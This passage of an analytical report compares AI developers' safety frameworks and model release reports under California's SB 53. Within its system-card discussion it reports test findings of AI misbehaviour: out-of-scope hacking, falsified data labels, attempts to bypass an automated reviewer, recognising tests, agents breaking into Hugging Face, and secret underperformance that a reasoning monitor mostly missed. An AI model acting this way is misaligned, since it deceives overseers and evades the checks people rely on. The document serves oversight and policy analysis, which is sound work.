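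OpenAI followed with its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after the act took effect. OpenAI says this document is its frontier AI framework under the California act. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it handles the most serious risks. It may have relied on the older document to satisfy the act between January and May.

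Definitions explain part of the split. Both compliance documents use roughly the same harm threshold as SB 53, 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, while the voluntary policies address much larger disasters. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to the grading sheets in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic's policy concerns existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Comparing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework therefore means comparing plans for catastrophes of very different sizes.

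Legal exposure probably explains some of the rest, though neither company gives it as a reason. The act binds a large developer to its framework, so breaking any firm promise in it could violate the law, and a company's lawyers have good reason to keep the promises modest. OpenAI's statement that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts fits this explanation, because it doesn't commit the company to consulting them. Anthropic put specific plans for outside review in its voluntary policy, though voluntary policies don't always make firmer promises. The same policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public targets for its safety work that the company calls "not hard commitments".

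The act does restrict what developers can say in their voluntary documents. It forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement, in its official framework or elsewhere, about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time are exempt. Anthropic could therefore break the law by misdescribing its safeguards in the Responsible Scaling Policy, but not by dropping a plan from that policy, unless it kept claiming to follow that plan.

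OpenAI's compliance document is also harder to interpret for California because the company wrote it for European law as well. OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for both the Californian and the European concept, and some of its promises apply only in Europe. For example, it promises to write and carry out a remediation plan for the purposes of the European Union's code of practice if it finds that it has not followed the framework, but it makes no such promise for California.

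For other companies, it may be unclear whether a published policy is an SB 53 framework. Google DeepMind lists four versions of one framework, the first from May 2024, long before the act. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The list includes Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42, as well as the five best-known American developers. Companies began publishing such policies voluntarily in 2023, and sixteen promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to do so. A policy on METR's list therefore doesn't show that its owner has trained a model above SB 53's compute threshold or accepts that the act applies to it.

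### Five developers side by side

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all have documents that cover capability thresholds, the use of third parties and risk from internal use. Their practices could easily differ on all three.

| Developer and document | Capability thresholds | Use of third parties | Risk from internal use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF, March 2026) and Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP, July 2026) | FCF: risk tiers for each category; counts harm from more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. RSP: thresholds mostly in words | FCF: consults experts when identifying risks. RSP: aims for outside review of its risk reports, and promises it at the threshold for automated research | FCF: mainly models released outside the company; "some internal uses" may also fall under it | Future of Life Institute; Anthropic |
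| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, in words; counts harm from more than 50 deaths or $1 billion | "May" seek input from outside experts and evaluators | Covers internal use "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight | OpenAI |
| Google: Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Critical Capability Levels, based on the main foreseeable paths to severe harm; no figure for harm | Involves outsiders "where required or appropriate" | Covers internal deployment and misaligned models | Future of Life Institute; Google DeepMind |
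| Meta: Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Moderate, high and critical, according to how far a model could contribute to eight listed outcomes | Brings in outside experts on threats where it thinks them relevant | Treats internal deployment as one kind of deployment; the critical level also covers continued development | Future of Life Institute |
| xAI: Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Malicious use that risks more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage; five restricted steps towards chemical and biological weapons | Worked with outside specialists on chemical and biological threats | Loss of control is one of its two headline risks | Future of Life Institute |

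The harm thresholds can be ranked. xAI's starts at more than 100 deaths, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's start at more than 50, so xAI's definition covers fewer events. The ranking is of limited use because the Legislature chose the number that Anthropic and OpenAI share, and xAI's document dates from 20 August 2025, before Newsom signed the act. The Future of Life Institute still listed that version in June 2026. The act's own definition starts at more than 50 deaths regardless of xAI's threshold.

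A reader can also rank the promises on outside review, but only by counting Anthropic's voluntary policy. Anthropic plans to publish regular risk reports on its models and aims to have independent outsiders review the reports. It promises a review by at least one disinterested expert once its models can automate research on a large scale. OpenAI promises nothing comparable in its compliance framework, and the index's reviewers found no audit arrangement in the frameworks of Google, Meta or xAI. Without Anthropic's voluntary policy, there is little to rank, because OpenAI, Google and Meta each decide for themselves when to ask an outsider, and wording such as "may" or "where required or appropriate" doesn't show which of them would ask more often.

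The capability thresholds differ, but they can't be ranked by strictness. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one for a model that helps a beginner make a known chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI's second tier applies when a model gives someone with a basic relevant technical background "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold applies when a model can "significantly" help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a weapon and also to deploy it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that could coach a novice through producing a pathogen but couldn't help spread it would cross OpenAI's line and arguably not Anthropic's. That makes OpenAI's line look stricter, but neither company attaches a number to "meaningful" or "significantly", so readers can't tell whether the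 two require the same amount of help.

The thresholds for AI research differ more. Anthropic's is close to a measurement. The company would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a tier for loss of control, in which a model outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and can hide from monitoring. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for the risks of self-improvement. The two companies worry about related things, but a reader couldn't tell from the two texts which threshold a model should cross first.

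Most entries on internal use are too vague to show whether the companies differ. Anthropic covers "some internal uses" and is still developing separate processes for others, while OpenAI covers internal use "in some cases". Neither phrase identifies the cases, so the two companies' practices could be the same or opposite. Google's and xAI's entries show that both companies have considered models escaping control, but not how they handle their own use of those models. Meta's entry is clearer because its critical level can apply to further development of a model before any release, unlike a framework built around release. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI, of the nine companies it assessed, disclosed how its external tests relate to its internal use. OpenAI reported that outside testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

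The frameworks are easier to compare on questions answered by a list or a name, such as which risks each company covers. OpenAI and Google cover harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, although OpenAI has set no tiers for it. Meta's main categories are cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and loss of control, and it lists nuclear and radiological threats as emerging. Meta considers only outcomes that nobody could bring about today without general-purpose AI, and whose effects are immediate or cannot be remedied.

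The public can also compare who has the authority, on paper, to stop a release. According to the index's reviewers, OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews risky releases. They found no clear decision-making authority at Google DeepMind, no board power over releases in Meta's framework, and no defined decision-maker at xAI. Anthropic names a Responsible Scaling Officer. However, readers can learn little from a job title about how often its holder would stop a release.

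### When a framework changes

A large frontier developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The section of SB 53 that sets this rule does not define "material," require the developer to mark what changed, or require it to keep the old version online. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy nevertheless includes a changelog of nine dated versions, and OpenAI has promised a changelog with its reasons for material updates.

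The obvious test of the rule is version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The previous version committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry standard by itself. One Future of Life Institute reviewer saw this as a retreat from a unilateral pause to "consideration" of a pause, depending on competitors. The new version also introduced the risk reports and the roadmap, which the news report *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy* emphasized. Both descriptions are accurate, since the same document reduced Anthropic's commitments and increased its disclosures.

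The 30-day duty probably did not apply to Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had named its compliance framework as the SB 53 document two months earlier, and it described the rewritten policy as voluntary. The policy arguably still falls under the act because it also describes how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk. It defines "catastrophic" differently, but a biological weapon of the kind it discusses would easily kill more than 50 people, which would bring it within the act. However, the act requires each developer to publish a framework, not every safety policy it has, and a company that publishes one document covering all ten topics appears to have complied. The section does not address developers that keep two such documents.

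The duty may well have applied to a less publicized change. The Future of Life Institute dates the latest version of Anthropic's compliance framework to March 2026, the month after the rewrite. If that update was material, Anthropic had to publish a justification for it within 30 days. That justification would be the first thing to look for to learn what the law holds Anthropic to.

If the duty had covered the February rewrite, Anthropic would probably have met it easily, because the policy contains its own justification. Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this hasn't happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for, so a reader can see that it changed its policy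 in anticipation of pressure. In giving this reason, Anthropic doesn't name the competitors it had in mind or mention whether any of its own models was close to triggering the old promise. A reader would need both facts to judge whether the reason was good.

Anthropic's new text is unusually easy to examine in one respect, because a table lists its own plans for each threshold beside its recommendations for the industry. For AI that could help a well-resourced team develop a new biological weapon, it recommends defences that can stop even well-staffed attackers, and suggests that this means roughly RAND's fourth security level. Its own plan for the same threshold is to extend its existing protections, which include filters on harmful requests and controls on access, to more kinds of use, and to help policymakers detect such threats early. The table in effect shows the gap between what Anthropic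 thinks necessary and what it promises. A company that published only its promises would look more consistent, and a careless reader might think it safer.

The index's reviewers saw the opposite of the race to the top that defenders of disclosure hope for. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the reviewers found similar weakening at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The dates support only part of this. Google and Meta published their current versions in April 2026, within two months of Anthropic's rewrite. But the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors dates from April 2025, ten months before the rewrite, so Anthropic can't have caused that change and may have been following OpenAI. Outsiders could at least see the promises loosening and name the companies responsible,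 which is the first half of the mechanism that Bommasani and colleagues described. In the second half, criticism makes a company reverse course, which Anthropic hadn't done by July 2026, when version 3.4 kept the split between its own plans and its recommendations.

### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has tried to compare companies using documents like these. For the edition it published in July 2026, it collected public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each a 35-question survey, which five answered. It sorted the material under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven reviewers, most of them academics, then gave the companies letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise.

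One domain covers safety frameworks, using four indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. Reviewers looked at how a company identifies risks, whether it turns its risk tolerance into measurable limits, how it reduces risks, and who is responsible for them. The institute wanted the measurable limits to specify what level a particular safeguard must reach when a measure of danger passes a given level.

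Anthropic received a B–, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C– and xAI a D. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai received a D–, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Besides the weakened promises, a persistent complaint was that companies rarely express their thresholds in numbers, so the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The order is at least plausible, since the tracker of the Seoul commitments had also put Anthropic first with a B–.

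The letter grades are less helpful because they don't show who has published a framework. xAI has published one and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have not, yet xAI's grade is only one step away from theirs. The two Chinese companies got some credit for having safety teams and signing general commitments.

Readers also can't trace a grade back to its reasons, because the Future of Life Institute let reviewers weight the indicators as they saw fit and published the average for each domain but kept individual grades confidential. It gave reviewers the relevant provisions of SB 53 as background but did not ask them to grade against the act, so a B– is not a finding about compliance.

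The reviewers also worked from unequal sets of documents. For Anthropic, the grading sheets cover both the voluntary policy and the compliance framework written for California. For OpenAI, they list the voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, but not the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published six days before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The sheets also use version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, although version 3.3 had taken effect on 26 May. Anthropic issued four further versions in the four and a half months after the February rewrite, so an index published twice a year will have trouble staying current.

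The institute says it can't verify what companies claim, and it assumes that their official reports are true. It did not try to grade how much they invest in protecting their model weights, which is part of SB 53's seventh topic, because they disclose so little about it.

The institute also campaigns on the subject it grades. In the domain on information sharing, it counts whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether the company backed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. These can affect the overall grade but not the grade for frameworks. The overall grade also calls for caution because the institute reports OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text, on a scale where a C+ is worth 2.3.

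The institute's grading sheets are more useful than its grades because they place each company's wording under the same headings, with page numbers. Readers can check that xAI's threshold starts at 100 deaths, or that Google gives no figure, without relying on a reviewer's opinion. SB 53 could have required companies to supply similar sheets themselves.

### What would settle the question

The quickest test would be for the institute to publish each reviewer's grades for safety frameworks, which it already has. Readers could then see whether experts who read the same evidence ranked the companies in the same order. Close agreement would suggest that the frameworks are at least roughly comparable, while wide disagreement would mean that the average grades look more precise than is justified by the frameworks' texts.

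A harder test of the thresholds would be to give several independent readers all five companies' documents and ask which thresholds a model with well-known abilities crosses. The readers would probably agree about very weak and very strong models. If they disagree about cases such as a model that enables a novice to grow a pathogen but not spread it, the thresholds aren't comparable in the cases that matter.

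Companies could make that test much easier by publishing the scores they use as triggers. OpenAI writes that it decides in advance what level of test performance would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Its framework doesn't give those levels, and its final decision rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Scores would also need a common unit, like the one METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) uses for cyberattacks. In that draft, a model crosses the line if it can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. If one company set its line at eight hours and another at forty, readers could tell which was stricter. METR doesn't claim that its draft would make anyone safe. An eight-hour line could also become outdated quickly as models improve, which is the danger the act's defenders warned of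 when they argued against locking in methods early.

The November 2026 Carnegie report by Singer and co-authors lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still faces. No agency can now write a binding template, as ARI complained, so a mandatory one would need another bill. Companies could act sooner, because each must review its framework at least once a year. OpenAI has promised to finish its first assessment within twelve months of the act taking effect, by the start of 2027. If OpenAI and Anthropic then replaced "in some cases" and "some internal uses" with a list of the uses they cover, readers could compare the two companies on internal use for the first time.

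## What release reports let a reader compare

A safety framework covers all of a developer's models and may go a year between reviews. A transparency report covers a single model, and the developer must publish it by the day it releases that model. Readers can use it to see how the company applied its thresholds to a real system. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra also includes trigger scores that the company left out of its framework.

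### Seven basic items and four summaries

California requires every frontier developer to publish seven items with each release:

1. the address of its website;
2. a way for a person to contact it;
3. the model's release date;
4. the languages the model supports;
5. the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
6. its intended uses;
7. any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

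A large frontier developer must also summarise:

1. its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model under its framework;
2. the results of those assessments;
3. the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
4. any other steps it took to follow its framework for that model.

Anyone can compare the seven basic items across companies, but a developer could supply all seven without having run any safety tests. The items on intended uses and restrictions are the most relevant to safety, and even they may not distinguish one model from another. Anthropic (2026) summarises each of its Claude models in a table on its Transparency Hub. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper companion to Claude Opus 5.5, the entry for acceptable uses refers readers to the company's general usage policy.

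The act doesn't specify the length of the four safety summaries, their units or the tests behind them. A developer could summarise its results in one sentence or a hundred pages, and could describe third-party involvement by naming the testers or only giving their number. The act encourages but doesn't require disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practice. In its findings, the Legislature called for standardised reporting, but the only items with a standard form have little to do with safety. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have to report only those items.

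### When a developer owes a report

A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The act defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer can therefore give an unfinished model to outside testing firms without publishing a report, and its own staff can use the model heavily without one. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra has a section on "internal deployment", which isn't deployment under the act's definition.

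Astra's release shows how the definition applies to a staged launch. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra*, before the launch, that only a group of testers would at first get the model's most advanced hacking abilities. On 3 September 2026 it released the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Those organisations were third parties who could use the model, so the duty applied from the first day, and OpenAI published its report that day.

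Testers are harder to classify. A security firm may probe Astra for weaknesses, which is evaluating it, and also use Astra to find weaknesses in the firm's own software, which is using it. The act doesn't specify how to decide which purpose is primary, so if a company gave a model only to selected "testers" for several months, a reader might not know whether the company had to publish a report.

The act doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to count, so two companies could make the same change to a model and only one would have to publish a report. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish any criterion.

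OpenAI has tended to add to an existing report. On 22 September it added an appendix to the Astra report for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later it added another for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. It may not have had to report on the agents, because the duty applies to models and dots are a new product built on an existing model, but an agent that works unattended could raise risks that a chatbot doesn't. Anthropic, by contrast, published separate reports for Claude Opus 4.8 in late May and Claude Opus 5 eight weeks later. The number of release reports would therefore be a poor measure of which company reports more.

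A developer doesn't have to write a separate document for California if the required information appears in a larger one, such as a system card. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explained that companies already publishing system cards could meet the duty by continuing to do so. This saves duplication, but readers have to find the four summaries themselves. In the Astra card, OpenAI's ratings under its safety policy come in the tenth section, after sections on teenagers, health advice and factual errors.

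Developers can also revise a card after release. The act requires a developer to publish and justify material changes to its framework within 30 days, but has no such rule for transparency reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both log their changes. Anthropic's log for Opus 4.8 lists a correction to the description of one test. According to its log for Astra, on 9 September OpenAI removed a chart comparing how often models reason about being graded, "to reduce confusion". Someone reading the card the next day could tell from the log that the chart had existed, but couldn't see it.

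### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers all four summaries in detail. OpenAI rated Astra in the three areas of its Preparedness Framework: Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical risks, and below High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

For biology, OpenAI reports the scores it uses as triggers. Four tests concern the High level, which covers helping a novice create a known threat. Because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, it reports each score twice, once as measured and once with every refusal counted as a success.

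| Test | Trigger | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Above the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | Yes |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | No |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | Only with refusals counted |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | Yes |

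OpenAI concluded that Astra was above the trigger on three of the four tests. Without the adjustment for refusals, Astra would have been above it on two. A company that reported only raw scores could make the same model look less capable, and the effect would grow as the company trained the model to refuse more. OpenAI's method is cautious because it gives an upper limit on what the model can do, but the act doesn't require other developers to use it.

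OpenAI's Critical level in biology covers models that could help experts develop new threats. OpenAI used four tests for it, and Astra did not reach the trigger on any of them. On one, in which a model predicts whether altered viral shells will package properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a trigger of 0.600. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 0.529. OpenAI calls its triggers at this level preliminary, and it consulted a survey of 14 outside experts for three of them.

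OpenAI is less precise elsewhere. Astra fixed 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments. OpenAI writes that this was below its trigger for High in self-improvement, but doesn't state the trigger in the text.

For cybersecurity the Critical threshold is a description. A model meets it in one of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity, and build working exploits for them, in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
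- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's own experts supplied much of the evidence. They gave Astra an initial goal, up to 64 helper agents and no expert advice. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a widely used browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found and exploited a flaw in the core of an operating system within 12 hours.

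Irregular, an outside security company, got weaker results than OpenAI's internal test. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges. The findings may not conflict, since the two teams used different targets. They do suggest that the Critical rating depends more on OpenAI's internal test than on outside confirmation, which readers can learn only because OpenAI published both sets of results.

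Irregular was one of several outside testers:

| Tester | What it examined | Access and limits | A main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Attacks outside the permitted scope of simulated hacking exercises; abilities that could help a model evade monitoring | Simulated networks; little time; could not complete some of its monitoring tests | Out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs, falling to 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly ruled out internet access |
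| Apollo Research | Strategic deception and sabotage | Three days | Falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| SecureBio | Biological abilities and refusals | Pre-release versions, including one trained not to refuse | Highest scores it had seen on two virology tests |
| Irregular | Hacking | Isolated systems without public internet access | Large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol; no success against fully hardened targets |
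| Gray Swan | Malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads | 1,810 selected attacks | Estimated 8.5% success for attackers given 15 tries, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Four unnamed firms | Prompts that get around refusals | Partial view of which safeguard blocked an attempt | No attack that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one |

This goes well beyond the "extent" of third-party involvement that the act requires developers to report. It includes some of the details that the July 2025 version of the bill would have required, such as how much access the testers had. In describing these tests, OpenAI doesn't say whether it paid the testers or what it barred them from disclosing. The July version would have required developers to report those restrictions on disclosure.

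Readers need to know a test's limits as well as its findings. Apollo found that, at one of the highest reasoning settings, Astra's written reasoning identified the situation as a test in 41% of samples. Because of that and the short testing window, Apollo considered Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way. If another company reported only that "Apollo Research tested the model and found low rates of deception", its report would satisfy the act and look more reassuring than OpenAI's.

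For the fourth summary, which covers the other steps taken under its framework, OpenAI describes safeguards against misuse and against the model acting on its own. Automated monitors check conversations for dangerous biology and hacking, and another monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions when it uses tools. Vetted users can get fuller access for security or biological research. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the safeguards, and the company's leadership then judged them sufficient for release.

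### Two companies, two kinds of rating

Anthropic's cards are also long, but their main findings take a different form. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports evaluations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and the risk of serious misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, came out six weeks before Astra's.

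| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 September 2026 | 28 May 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
| Policy behind the ratings | Preparedness Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Headline finding | Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, below High for AI self-improvement | Does not advance capabilities beyond Anthropic's most capable model | Not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5; no new worrying signs of misalignment |
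| Yardstick | OpenAI's own levels | An earlier Anthropic model | An earlier Anthropic model, which the company judged to pose "very low alignment risk" |

OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra and Anthropic's "very low" rating for Opus 5 measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that Astra is more dangerous. OpenAI's levels describe what a model could do before any safeguards are applied, while Anthropic's rating describes how likely it thinks the model is to cause harm through misaligned behaviour. The same highly capable model could receive both ratings without either company being wrong.

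The risk areas the two companies assess only partly overlap. Both cover biological and chemical weapons and automated AI research. OpenAI's most serious rating is for hacking, which isn't among the three areas Anthropic lists under its policy for Opus 4.8. The lack of a hacking rating doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is worse at hacking than Astra. Anthropic gives an overall judgement of misalignment risk, while OpenAI reports many separate test results and concludes that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

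Anthropic's relative findings also require readers to consult other documents. Someone who wants to know how much help Opus 5 could give a weapons-maker learns that it is no more capable overall than Fable 5, and then has to open the Fable 5 card. This sensibly avoids repeating a full assessment for a less capable model, but it means that a reader who compares only the Opus 5 card with one other card is comparing a reference to another document with a set of scores.

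OpenAI and Anthropic also rate their models under policies other than the ones they named as their SB 53 frameworks. The act calls for summaries of assessments done under the framework. The same tests may well serve both the policy and the framework, but readers have to work out for themselves what a Preparedness rating of High means for a commitment in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, or what a finding under the Responsible Scaling Policy means for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework.

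Google, Meta and xAI each define their thresholds in their own terms, so adding developers to the comparison would add more scales. A "critical" level in a release report would mean something different at OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Companies could still report the same test alongside their own ratings, but the Astra card shows that scores on a shared test may not be comparable if they are calculated differently. OpenAI scored Astra on 322 virology questions from SecureBio, and SecureBio separately reported a score on what appears to be the same test. OpenAI's score was 55.8% as measured and 63.1% with refusals counted as successes. SecureBio's was 57.8%, leaving out the questions the model refused. If one developer published its score as measured and a rival counted refusals as successes, readers could mistake a seven-point gap caused by the scoring method for a difference between models.

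A single company's scores can also change when it revises a test. OpenAI measured how often GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked its action, and first put the rate at 5%. After it slightly updated the test, the same model's rate was 7.3%. OpenAI warns in the card that its new scores are generally not directly comparable with those in earlier cards, because its tests and graders change. It has also retired several hacking and biology tests, mostly because models had come close to perfect scores or the tests had proved unreliable. Those are good reasons, but the changes leave readers with only short series of comparable scores, even for one developer.

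### What a reader can still infer

The safest comparison is between a model and its predecessor from the same company, on the same version of a test. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 34 serious flags for misbehaviour with Astra and 73 with Sol. Readers can reasonably conclude that Astra behaves better than Sol on this kind of work, but not that OpenAI's models behave better than Anthropic's. Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained the difference in flags, OpenAI dropped the cases where either model showed such awareness, and the gap remained.

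Outside testers allow some comparison between companies. SecureBio said Astra's virology scores were the highest it had seen, which compares Astra with every model SecureBio had tried on those tests, regardless of developer. OpenAI names only its own models in reporting the result. If SecureBio published its full list of scores, readers would have a ranking that didn't depend on any developer's scale.

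OpenAI published benchmark comparisons of Astra with two rival models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Astra led on most of them, according to Patience (2026) in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. But on safety, the Astra card compares the model mainly with OpenAI's own earlier ones. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI can't run a rival's model with the safeguards switched off, which many of these tests require. Two companies could still agree on a test and each run it on its own models.

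A reader can also learn what a company is willing to admit. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. When OpenAI told the model to perform badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with almost all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried to underperform in secret. A rival that never ran the test would have nothing similar to report, so ranking companies by the number of alarming findings in their cards would penalise the ones that tested most thoroughly.

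### A new duty or an old habit

Anthropic offers the clearest comparison of system cards from before and after the act took effect. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5, published before 2026, covers tests of safeguards, honesty and behaviour as an agent, an alignment assessment, and the evaluations that its Responsible Scaling Policy requires. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) covers almost the same topics in almost the same order. The most visible addition to its summary is a set of tests of users' wellbeing, which is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

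The evaluations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy come last in the summaries for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but first in those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which makes the act's risk summaries easier to find. The change could be a response to the law, but Anthropic's rewrite of the policy in February is at least as likely an explanation.

An accident explains some of the new material in OpenAI's Astra card better than the law does. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether models attack computers outside their assigned task. It also drew on the incident for its tests of unplanned communication between agents. The act did not require these particular tests. OpenAI also tightened its controls on training and internal use in response to the incident.

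Anthropic had expected the bill to formalise what it already did. Judging by its cards, the law seems to have done that, at least for Anthropic.

The law could still be useful, because a developer that releases a model without a system card, or publishes one weeks late, now risks a penalty. Before 2026, doing so broke no California transparency rule of this kind. But a reader can't tell from two similar Anthropic cards, one from before 2026 and one from after, whether the law had no effect or stopped the company from cutting back.

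The law should have a larger effect on companies that used to publish less. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that four of seven companies reported no substantive testing for large-scale dangers. If those four now publish such tests with each release, the law is probably part of the reason. But they may also be able to comply by publishing a paragraph that mentions an assessment without giving scores, which wouldn't help readers much.

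A reader could settle much of this with documents that are already public. They would take the last few major releases before 1 January 2026 and the first few after it from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and record which of the eleven items the developer published for each release and how many days after launch. Routine items such as supported languages and contact details would be useful, because a company has little reason of its own to put them in a safety document. If they began to appear in January 2026, the company was probably writing with the act in mind, and any safety information that appeared at the same time would be easier to credit to the law.

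A second comparison would use models that fall below the act's compute threshold. If a developer still published full reports for these models, that would suggest it reports out of habit, while shorter reports would suggest the law is the reason. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna might be good cases for this, but OpenAI would first have to disclose how much compute it used to train them.

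## What redaction and summarising take out

A long release report, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, can still leave out the result a reader most needs. A developer can redact a passage, which the act allows and regulates. It can also summarise a test in one vague sentence or never run it, and most readers wouldn't notice.

### The redaction clause

California lets a frontier developer redact a framework or transparency report when the redaction is "necessary" for one of five purposes:

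- to protect the developer's trade secrets (roughly, information that is valuable because rivals don't have it);
- to protect the developer's cybersecurity;
- to protect public safety;
- to protect the national security of the United States;
- to comply with a federal or state law.

Redactions must be "necessary", which is a fairly demanding standard. It shouldn't cover a test result that is merely embarrassing, and commercial sensitivity short of a trade secret isn't a listed ground for redaction. But the developer decides whether its own redactions qualify, and nobody has to approve them before publication.

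A developer that redacts a document must describe in the published version what kind of information it removed and justify the removal, except where those details would reveal what it is protecting. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 doesn't give the state a copy of the unredacted text, and it has no provision letting the Attorney General request one, as the vetoed SB 1047 would have. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, according to *California SB 53*, a compliance guide from the law firm Nelson Mullins. In a lawsuit, the state could seek the text through discovery. Before that, California's Government Code lets heads of state departments subpoena records when they investigate matters within their jurisdiction, and the Attorney General could probably use that power here. The text should still exist because of the five-year rule. But the Attorney General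 would first need a reason to ask for it, and is unlikely to find one in a well-worded redaction note.

### Redacted, summarised or never tested

An invented example shows how differently these omissions look on the page. A developer asks 40 chemistry graduates to plan how to make a toxic agent. Half of them can use its new model and half have only the internet. Experts judge 9 of the 20 plans made with the model workable, and 4 of the 20 made without it. If the developer redacted a sensitive detail, its report might read:

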